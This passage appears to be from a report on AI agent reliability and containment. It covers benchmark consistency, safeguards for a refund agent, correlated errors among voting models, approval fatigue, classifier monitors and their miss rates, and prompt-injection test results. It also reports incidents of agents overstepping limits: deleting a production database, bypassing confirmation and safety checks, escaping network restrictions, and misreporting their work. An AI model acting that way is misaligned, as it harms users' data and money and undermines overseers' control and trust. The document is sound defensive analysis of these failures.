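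Rewording tasks reduced agents' accuracy more than technical faults did. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but scores for robustness to rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. When tasks were reworded, the most accurate agent kept 88% of its accuracy, falling from 79% to about 70%.

The fault test was mild, however. It selected 20% of tool calls to fail, but the published code retried each of those calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. By this arithmetic, only about 2% of all calls returned a fault to the agent. High scores therefore don't show that agents can cope with a long outage.

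The rewording test is flawed because the new versions did not always pose the same problem. One of the researchers' examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, so the agent only has to find the population. Differences between the original and reworded scores may therefore partly reflect changes in difficulty.

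Newer models broke rules much less often in the airline tasks. The most common violation was getting the amount of a charge or refund wrong.

Over two years, accuracy rose steadily on both the airline tasks and GAIA, while overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the fixed tools and procedures of customer service may make consistent behavior easier there than on the open web.

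### Whether more capable agents will be reliable anyway

One objection to measuring reliability is that more capable models will become reliable without special effort. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and even below perfect accuracy, gains in accuracy can bring much larger gains in repeated success. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts (pass^8) rises from 43% to 92%. Noticing and repairing mistakes is also a capability, and it has a large effect on long tasks.

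The GAIA scores partly support this view. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. However, an agent with 50 percentage points more accuracy typically scored only about 0.09 higher on reliability. Part of the correlation also comes from how reliability is scored, since an overconfident agent gets a worse predictability score simply by failing more often.

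Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only near perfect accuracy, and current models are far from that on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain true for some time because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Meanwhile, two agents with the same accuracy can need very different handling. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks, but this doesn't work for an agent that fails unpredictably.

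GPT-5.5 was one of the newest models in the study, but its outcome consistency on GAIA was the third lowest. Princeton's *Agent*, a page of the model's results on both benchmarks, lists an overall consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, so even for one model, a good score on one kind of work is a poor guide to its score on another.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so agents can become more dependable in the everyday sense while their reliability score stays flat. For example, an agent that always solves the same 30% of tasks and always fails the rest has perfect outcome consistency. A successor that always solves 75% has the same consistency, although it can be relied on for more than twice as many tasks. Similarly, the agent that solved only 25.7% of GAIA has a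 higher overall reliability score than GPT-5.5, but few people would want to depend on it. The score is most useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy, and pass^k is a better guide to how much work an agent can do dependably.

Greater capability makes agents more dependable, but the study gives little reason to expect it to eliminate variation between attempts. The results for discrimination were mixed, so there is also little reason to expect more capable agents to know which tasks they will fail. Anyone deploying an agent still needs to measure its consistency and its ability to predict failure separately.

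The evidence for a general gap between capability and reliability is also fairly thin. It comes from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and each was run with only one harness. A different harness might change the results a good deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC puzzles. The researchers tested OpenAI's models through the company's older programming interface, which doesn't carry a model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and this may have hurt GPT-5.5's results. On the other hand, setting randomness to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

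The study also changed one condition at a time, but a real customer may send a badly worded request while a booking system is failing. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents with repeated attempts, altered tasks and injected faults, and combines the results into a "reliability surface". A company could run a similar test on its own tasks, repeating each one several times in customers' own words while switching off the tools that fail most often in practice.

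## Building a dependable product from a model that makes mistakes

A company that builds on a language model can't stop the model from making mistakes, but it can choose which steps to give the model, check the results and limit how far an error spreads. For example, an online shop that receives 500 refund requests a day might want an agent to answer customers' questions about refunds, pay the simple claims and pass the rest to staff.

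### Deciding what counts as a failure

Pan and colleagues require three things for a reliability claim: a definition of failure, an operating envelope, and evidence. The shop can settle the first two before it chooses a model and gather the evidence afterwards.

The agent fails if it misstates the refund policy, pays the wrong amount, reports a refund that did not go through, or keeps a case that it should hand to a person. It also fails if it hands over a simple case, because otherwise it could get a perfect record by handing over every case. The agent is used only for English-language chats about orders of up to £100 from the shop's own website. Orders from other sellers and suspected fraud go straight to staff.

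Within these limits, the shop wants to claim that the agent handles at least 97% of conversations without a failure and pays the wrong amount in fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds. The shop keeps the two figures separate because a wrong payment does more damage than a needless handoff.

Engineers look for trouble in advance with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways a system could fail and work out the cause, the severity, the means of detection and a safeguard for each. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI systems. A short version for the refund agent might look like this:

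| Failure | Likely cause | Severity | How the shop would notice | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes an old refund policy | The agent searches a collection that still contains the old page | Medium for one customer, high if it repeats | Daily test questions with known answers | One approved policy page with an owner and a review date |
| Pays the wrong amount, or pays twice | The model does the sum itself, or repeats a payment request after a delay | High | Daily comparison of payments with orders | Code calculates the amount, and the payment system ignores repeats |
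| Reports a refund that did not go through | The payment tool returns an error, but the model writes its usual reply | Medium | Comparison of replies with payment records | Code sends the confirmation, and only after a successful payment |
| Keeps a case that needs a person | The request falls outside the written procedure | Medium to high | Staff read a sample of closed chats | Rules that send certain kinds of case to staff |

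Quoting an old policy can do more harm in total than making a wrong payment, even though each mistake seems less serious. If 100 customers a day ask about sale items and the policy page for those items is out of date, the agent will mislead all of them until someone notices, and every conversation will look normal. Pan and colleagues mention a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

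All four safeguards are outside the model, so the shop could keep them if it changed models. However, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that controls on an agent's information, memory and actions are good practice whose effect on failures in real use has not yet been measured.

### Leaving less to the model

To handle a refund, the agent has to identify the order, find the policy that applies, judge whether the customer's reason qualifies, calculate the amount, make the payment and write a reply. A language model is useful for understanding the customer's message and writing the reply. Ordinary code can look up the order, calculate the amount and make the payment the same way every time.

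*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built this way at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers. When an agent needs both the carrier's tracking data and the bank's order record, code fetches them in a single step, so the model can't request them in the wrong sequence or lose one of the results. Any tool that takes an action must also be safe to call twice, because a model may repeat a request when a reply is slow or unclear. The refund shop could make its refunds safe to repeat by giving each one a reference number and paying only once per number.

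For policy questions, the agent can use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and answering from what it finds. Staff can correct a document in minutes, which they can't do with something a model learned in training. The reply can also link to the passage it relies on. But the agent's answers are only as current as the documents it searches. The maintenance assistant, for example, retrieved an outdated procedure.

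Checks are most useful when they don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. The shop can test the refund code on orders where it knows the right amount. It can also add a rule that blocks any refund made after the return period. A formal proof goes further by showing mathematically that the code obeys a rule for every possible input, such as never refunding more in total on an order than the customer paid. The proof covers cases nobody thought to test, but only for the rule as written, and it can't establish whether a parcel arrived broken.

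Where no rule can judge a reply, companies often use another language model as the judge. Nubank compared its judges with the majority decisions of three analysts. After tuning, the four judges with published results agreed with the majority on 73% to 89% of test cases. That may be accurate enough to compare two versions of an agent, if the judge's errors affect both about equally, but not to approve individual refunds.

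### Small steps with a check after each

Dividing a task into small steps gives more chances to catch an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). The paper's system, which ran on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, made every move correctly.

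On each call, the model received only the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The system called the model at least three times per step and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and called the model again.

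Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and every wrong answer proposes the same wrong move. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of choosing the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, a system that accepted the first answer every time would make about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would give the system a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and requiring a lead of three would raise that chance to 99.9%. If p is below 50%, voting makes errors more likely.

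The formula assumes that errors are independent, but on a few steps they were not, and one of those steps needed 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The method depends on features of the puzzle that most office work lacks. The position of the discs gives the next call all the information it needs about earlier moves. Software can check whether two answers match, so it can count votes. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, the answers would seldom match exactly, and the cost of running enough calls to reach agreement would rise exponentially with the length of the series. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

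Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the same puzzle perfectly. They used the puzzle to study whether models can follow a long procedure, but a business with steps this clear should write the program. The shop can still borrow the idea for steps that need a model. It can ask the model which of six listed reasons the customer gave for returning the item, rather than asking it to decide the whole case. Software can then reject any answer that isn't on the list, and the customer can confirm the choice.

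Dividing the work also has a drawback, because details can disappear between steps. The summary "item faulty", for example, may omit that the item is the third faulty replacement. Pan and colleagues recommend minimizing handoffs and passing on extracts from the original text.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Voting also needs answers that go wrong on different cases. Suppose the shop asks three models whether a refund is due, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

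3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

If all three always err on the same cases, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, just like a single model, and the shop pays for two extra models without reducing errors. Real models share some errors but not all. Suppose 5% of cases fool all three, and their other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more models that are fooled by the same cases cannot bring this below 5%.

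*Hidden Clones* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. If ρ is 0.5, three votes are worth 1.5 independent ones and thirty are worth only 1.9.

Recent measurements suggest that copies of one model are poor checks on each other. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed. With that overlap, two agents that each failed 10% of the time would both fail on about 9.5% of tasks, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company made no further detectable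 difference. The 90% figure comes from a single small model, so the overlap in failures may be lower for other models.

Larger groups have the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. Correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3% of the problems, so even the effective number of votes can overstate the benefit of combining models. With only 17 such problems, the true share of problems that all the models get wrong could be between about 3% and 8%.

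A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The voting rule should also depend on how serious each kind of error is, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) argues. The shop could pay automatically only when all three models agree that a claim is valid. If errors were independent, 0.1% of invalid claims would get through, and 27% of valid claims would go to staff. But if 5% of invalid claims fool all three models, at least 5% will get through even under this rule. Code that checks the delivery date is likely to catch more of these than a fourth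 model would, because it doesn't rely on interpreting the customer's story.

### Releasing the agent in stages

The shop should first run the agent on past requests that its developers did not use to design it. *CARE* (2026), which describes tests for customer-service agents, recommends checking each decision as well as the outcome, because a conversation that ends correctly can still include a reply that breaks company policy. The shop can also repeat cases, reword them and deliberately make tools fail, as Rabanser and colleagues did.

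A customer in a recorded conversation can't answer a new question from the agent, so Nubank also uses simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models play the customer and supply realistic tool results. The system can produce 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and it exposed faulty tool calls before they reached real customers.

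The simulated customers were much more talkative than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. The simulation ranked four versions of an agent in the same order as real use did, except that the middle two were swapped. A random ranking of four versions would match real use at least this well one time in six, although Alcobaça and colleagues describe the scores as highly correlated. Simulated tools also can't reveal faults in the real payment system.

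Next, the agent can run unseen alongside staff. It drafts replies to live requests, but staff answer the customers and the agent's payment tool stays off. In six days the shop would collect 3,000 comparisons between the agent's replies and staff's, based on current requests in customers' own words. Someone has to review the disagreements, because staff make mistakes too. This stage can't show how customers would react to the agent's replies.

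The agent can then serve a small share of customers. Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic and watches customer satisfaction, errors and transfers to staff. That is a lot of conversations at a large bank, but 1% of the shop's traffic is only five a day, so a failure that affects one conversation in 200 would take 40 days on average to appear. The shop would do better to start with more customers and have staff approve every payment.

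### What Nubank achieved

Gupta and colleagues report live comparisons for five agents. Satisfaction here is the share of customers who would recommend the service minus the share who would not. All figures are in percentage points.

| Agent's subject | Change in satisfaction | Change in cases resolved without staff | Satisfaction compared with expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
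| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

These are large improvements in real use, but the company measured them itself, and the size of each gain depends on what the agent replaced. For example, the earlier card-delivery agent could only search help articles or transfer the customer. Customers can also be satisfied with a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can even raise its agent's rating by sending difficult cases to staff, so satisfaction should be considered together with the share of cases resolved without staff. If the staff did get the harder cases, the last column may make the agents look better than they are.

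### Monitoring and retesting

An agent that worked at launch can get worse without anyone changing it, for example when customers start asking about new products or a delivery company changes its data format. This gradual change is called drift. The shop can look for it by asking the agent the same test questions every day and by tracking how often staff overrule the agent, how often tools fail and what customers ask about.

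A measure of reliability has to compare failures with the amount of use. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports from self-driving car tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019, which recorded each time a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 of these events and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate was higher, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with Waymo's 0.083. Waymo's rate also seemed to fall over time, but after accounting for variation in the monthly counts, the researchers could not distinguish the fall from no change.

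When the agent fails, someone should record the incident, find the cause, fix it and check that the failure rate drops. If the agent quoted an old policy, the log should show which page it retrieved. The fix should be to remove every expired page, because correcting only that one would leave the others for the agent to quote.

A product needs a full retest whenever its model changes, even when the new model is better overall. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model looked up the customer's data before answering only when explicitly instructed to. GPT-4.1 had done this based on context. One added instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then failed less often on most of the bank's tests.

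A model that performs better on average can still be much worse at a particular task. Alcobaça and colleagues later tested 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The model they chose left far fewer conversations incomplete than the existing one, but it failed 35.2% of the time when retrieving a card's status, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. They revised the prompt to reduce those failures before trying the model on customers. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for staff rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

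It is less clear how much to retest after a small edit. Gupta and colleagues say that changing one step of a procedure doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. Skipping the full retest saves time, but the model reads the prompt as a whole, so a new sentence about sale items could affect its answers about faulty ones. The shop could test the edited part thoroughly and everything else with a smaller set of cases.

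### The reliability case

A reliability case is a written argument that connects a claim to its evidence and states the limits of both. Pan and colleagues recommend writing one before giving a system more autonomy. The refund agent's might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Function | Answers refund questions and pays refunds of up to £100 |
| Operating envelope | English-language chats about orders from the shop's own website |
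| Claim | No failure in at least 97% of conversations, and a wrong amount in fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds |
| Evidence | 394 of 400 randomly chosen live conversations had no failure, and none of 3,200 varied test refunds had a wrong amount |
| Monitoring | Daily test questions, daily payment comparison, weekly review of closed chats |
| Known gaps | Few cases from the Christmas period, and no test of a long payment outage |
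| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the model, prompt, policy, tools or envelope |

The failure rate in the 400 conversations was 1.5%, but a sample of that size can only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3%, so the shop claims a 97% success rate rather than 98.5%. None of the 3,200 refunds had a wrong amount, so by the 3/n rule the upper limit on the rate of wrong refunds is just below 0.1%, also with 95% confidence.

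A change may invalidate only some of the evidence. A new refund policy affects the policy answers and perhaps the payment rules. A new model affects every step that relies on it, but tests of the payment code alone remain valid. If the shop wants to accept orders of up to £500, the agent may work as before, but the old evidence doesn't cover the new limit.

### What it costs, and when not to deploy

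These measures take a lot of work. Three analysts labelled between 90 and 888 examples for each of Nubank's judges. Most of the engineering effort in its simulation went into connecting the agent to simulated tools and keeping them consistent with the real ones. Development time fell from 21.2 days per version for the card-delivery agent to 4.4 days for its simulation-tested successor. But the successor started with the earlier agent's prompts and tools, so simulation may not explain all of the difference.

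Suppose a request costs the shop £3 when staff handle it and 50p when the agent does, including monitoring, so the agent saves £2.50. If the agent fails in 3% of conversations and each failure costs an average of £50, including the customer's losses, failures cost £1.50 per request. The shop would then gain £1 per request, even if staff never failed. With 300 such requests a day, that is about £110,000 a year before subtracting the cost of design and testing.

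If a failure cost £10,000 instead, the agent would have to fail in fewer than 1 in 4,000 requests to break even. Showing that would take about 12,000 trials without a failure. A small company that can't run that many should not release the agent because of a few hundred good results.

The shop also shouldn't deploy the agent if its staff can't agree on the right answers to past cases, because then no test could measure the failure rate. The same applies if an error would do lasting harm before anyone could correct it, if checking each answer takes as long as writing it, or if too few staff are available to handle the cases the agent passes on.

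A business that decides against an autonomous agent can still use a more limited tool. Pan and colleagues advise restricting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have proved effective in real use. The shop could have the model find the relevant policy and draft a reply for staff to edit. Their corrections would show how often the model is wrong.

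## Keeping a deployed agent within its limits

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's production database, which held its live data, during a code freeze, when nobody should change anything. The agent came from Replit, whose service builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist (2025) reports. But the software enforced neither the freeze nor the instruction. The agent was working in development, where programmers try out changes, and nothing in the software kept it away from the production database.

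When Lemkin asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the disaster 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent as writing, "I violated your explicit trust and instructions." A language model can write a plausible confession of panic whatever the real cause was.

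The agent also said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin then found that it worked, according to his post, reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025), however, says that he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund and said that such a deletion "should never be possible". Fortune reports that the company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. These changes protect the data even if the agent ignores its instructions again.

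### Why a good average is not enough

Rabanser and colleagues mention the Replit case alongside one in which OpenAI's agent Operator made an unauthorised purchase, bypassing the step where the user confirms. Both agents had seemed capable in internal assessments.

Suppose an agent saves $5 on every task but once in 10,000 tasks deletes something worth $100,000. Its success rate is 99.99%, yet over 10,000 tasks it saves about $50,000 and loses $100,000. If its permissions limit the damage to $1,000, it comes out about $49,000 ahead with the same failure rate.

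Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Controllability mostly concerns the damage. The paper reports that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access.

Only a small share of actions need strict control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is approximate because a Claude model made these judgments and did not always know whether an action was real.

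### Limiting the agent's access

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. An agent that writes sales reports needs to read the sales database but not delete anything from it. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account (a login for a program).

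These limits apply whether the agent makes a mistake, misreads an instruction or follows instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or file, an attack called prompt injection. Willison (2026) quotes an example from Anthropic: if passwords and other credentials never enter a sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent works, nobody can steal them from it.

Keeping test and live systems separate lets an agent experiment on a copy, though someone has to keep the copy realistic and move finished changes to the live system. The separation fails if the test system contains a password for the live one. Spending limits also restrict losses, but a limit on each payment does little if the agent can make any number of payments.

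Narrow access takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. People are tempted to grant more access than a task needs, and agents do this too. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automatic check caught the mismatch.

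Sandboxes can also have gaps. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures along permitted routes out of the network. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training, which should have had no internet access, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

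### Enforcing rules outside the model

Limiting which tools an agent can use can't allow a $50 refund but block a $5,000 one, because both use the same tool. A policy gate can do this. It is code between the agent and the tool that checks each request and refuses any that break a rule. Pan and colleagues say that the agent must not be able to waive the gate. Then, even if a customer talks the model into an unjustified payment, the code still checks the request against the same rules.

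The code also applies the rule even when there is a good reason for an exception, so a gate will block some legitimate requests, which staff have to handle. Agents can also get around a rule that covers one command but not others with the same effect. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A rule inside the database or payment system is harder to avoid than one attached to a single command, because every route to the data or money passes through that system.

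### Approval by habit

Human reviewers can catch harmful actions that no rule covers, but the agent has to wait for their approval, and reviewers who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them.

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's engineers reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's August figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

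An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It then checked whether auto mode, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions, would have blocked the same commands. The published totals imply these counts:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
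|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so owners of a real system may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict the decline over a session, and it probably affects more people than just paid testers.

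Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or tasks.

People seem to engage more when they review an agent's whole plan than when they review its commands one at a time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users must reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

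Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that users notice dangerous actions in time. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting data.

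### Using another model as the approver

Auto mode is Anthropic's main alternative to asking users for constant approval. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can review edits through version control. A second model, the classifier, reviews riskier actions such as running commands or contacting outside services.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes those so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

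A blocked agent is told why and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, its actions need manual approval again. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need to make about 5,000 harmless calls to reach twenty blocks through false alarms alone, so reaching that limit sooner suggests another problem.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them (about nine), though with so few cases the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

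Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A fixed rule is safer where one is possible, since a classifier can misjudge a request that a spending limit would block.

### Stopping an agent partway through

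Approving actions before they happen can miss problems that appear only after several actions that each looked harmless, so the operator also needs a way to stop the agent before it finishes. Closing the chat window may not be enough, because the agent may have started subagents, scheduled jobs or queued payments. A dependable stop also cancels those and withdraws the agent's access.

An agent that stops suddenly can leave work half done, for example with only half of a database's records converted to a new format. Developers can reduce this risk by dividing the work into steps that either finish completely or change nothing.

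The agent also has to stop quickly. In the OpenAI incident of 20 September, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds would make 900 calls in that time. Where a delay could cause harm, an automatic rule can suspend the agent first and let a person decide whether to restart it.

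### Logs the agent can't edit

Staff can use logs to find out which action caused damage, which other records it affected and whether anyone approved it. Logs don't prevent the first mistake unless a person or program monitors them as the agent works. They also take up storage, and they need their own access limits because they may contain customers' details or passwords.

An agent's summary of its actions may be false, and so may a log that the agent can edit. The tool or payment system should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. Auto mode's default rules block attempts to disable logging or to change the agent's own permissions.

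### Undoing the damage

Backups and rollback reduce the harm from mistakes that other safeguards miss. In the Replit case, Masad said the company had backups. But restoring an old version also removes good work done since then. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverts the user's edits as well as the AI's, along with database changes and the conversation with the agent.

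Backups are unreliable if the agent can delete them with the login it uses for its work, or if nobody has tested restoring them. Staging changes avoids some of these problems. The agent works on a copy, and the change goes live only after a person or a test has compared the copy with the original. For deletions, the system can hide the records for 30 days before erasing them. This takes up storage and delays the result, and it isn't suitable when the law or a customer requires immediate erasure.

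No backup can recall an email that someone has read, so actions outside the company's own systems need stricter limits beforehand.

### A refund of $4,000

Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $200. A customer writes that a shipment of laptops arrived broken, and the agent accepts the claim and sends the payment system a request for a $4,000 refund.

The agent's login allows refunds only on existing orders, to the original card, and up to $2,000 a day in total. The policy gate refuses the request because it exceeds the $200 limit. The agent might then try twenty refunds of $200. The daily limit would stop it after ten, but by then it would have paid out $2,000. The gate should therefore add up all refunds on the same order, which would block the second $200 refund.

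The gate sends the original request to a staff member, with the order, the delivery record, the customer's photographs and any earlier refunds. Any approval covers only this amount, order and card, and expires after use. The payment runs under the staff member's authority, so the agent's limit stays at $200.

Before the $4,000 refund goes out, someone notices six similar claims from new accounts. Staff suspend the agent's access and cancel its pending payments, including this one. The payment system logs every request, decision and approver, so staff can find any refunds that have already gone out. If the money had already reached the customer's card, the shop might have had to ask for it back or take legal action to recover it.

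The limit also affects how carefully staff review each request. If the limit is $200 and 2% of 500 daily requests exceed it, staff have ten to review. If the shop lowered the limit to $20 and 80% exceeded it, staff would have 400 to review and would probably start approving them by habit.

### Why instructions and training are not enough

Telling an agent its limits and training it to respect them would be simpler than building all of this, and training can achieve a lot. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injection. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic review, a check outside the model, reduced the GPT-5.6 Sol figure to 5.83%, stopping about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

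But good behaviour in one version of a model may not carry over to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to do more than it had permission to do, without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and describing its work.

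Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. This improvement and the regression may be connected, because persistence that helps an agent get past a software error can also lead it past a restriction. Jain described the balance as difficult, and OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression.

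The press accounts don't include failure rates, so it isn't clear how often the model exceeded its limits. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, which is a good reason to run such tests, but they can't cover every situation.

An agent can also recognise a limit and still cross it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with OpenAI's standard safeguards turned off, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions after reasoning that they were out of scope.

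OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 after scrapping an earlier release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives no results on how well the model stays within scope. It reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, a limit that doesn't depend on the models following instructions.

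External limits on an agent can't replace training. An agent with permission to email customers can send a rude or misleading message without breaking any access rule, and no set of rules could list every bad email in advance.

### When people switch the limits off

Every limit described here sometimes makes an agent slower or less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the original permission requests kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company where engineers hated supervising the requests, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip the checks.

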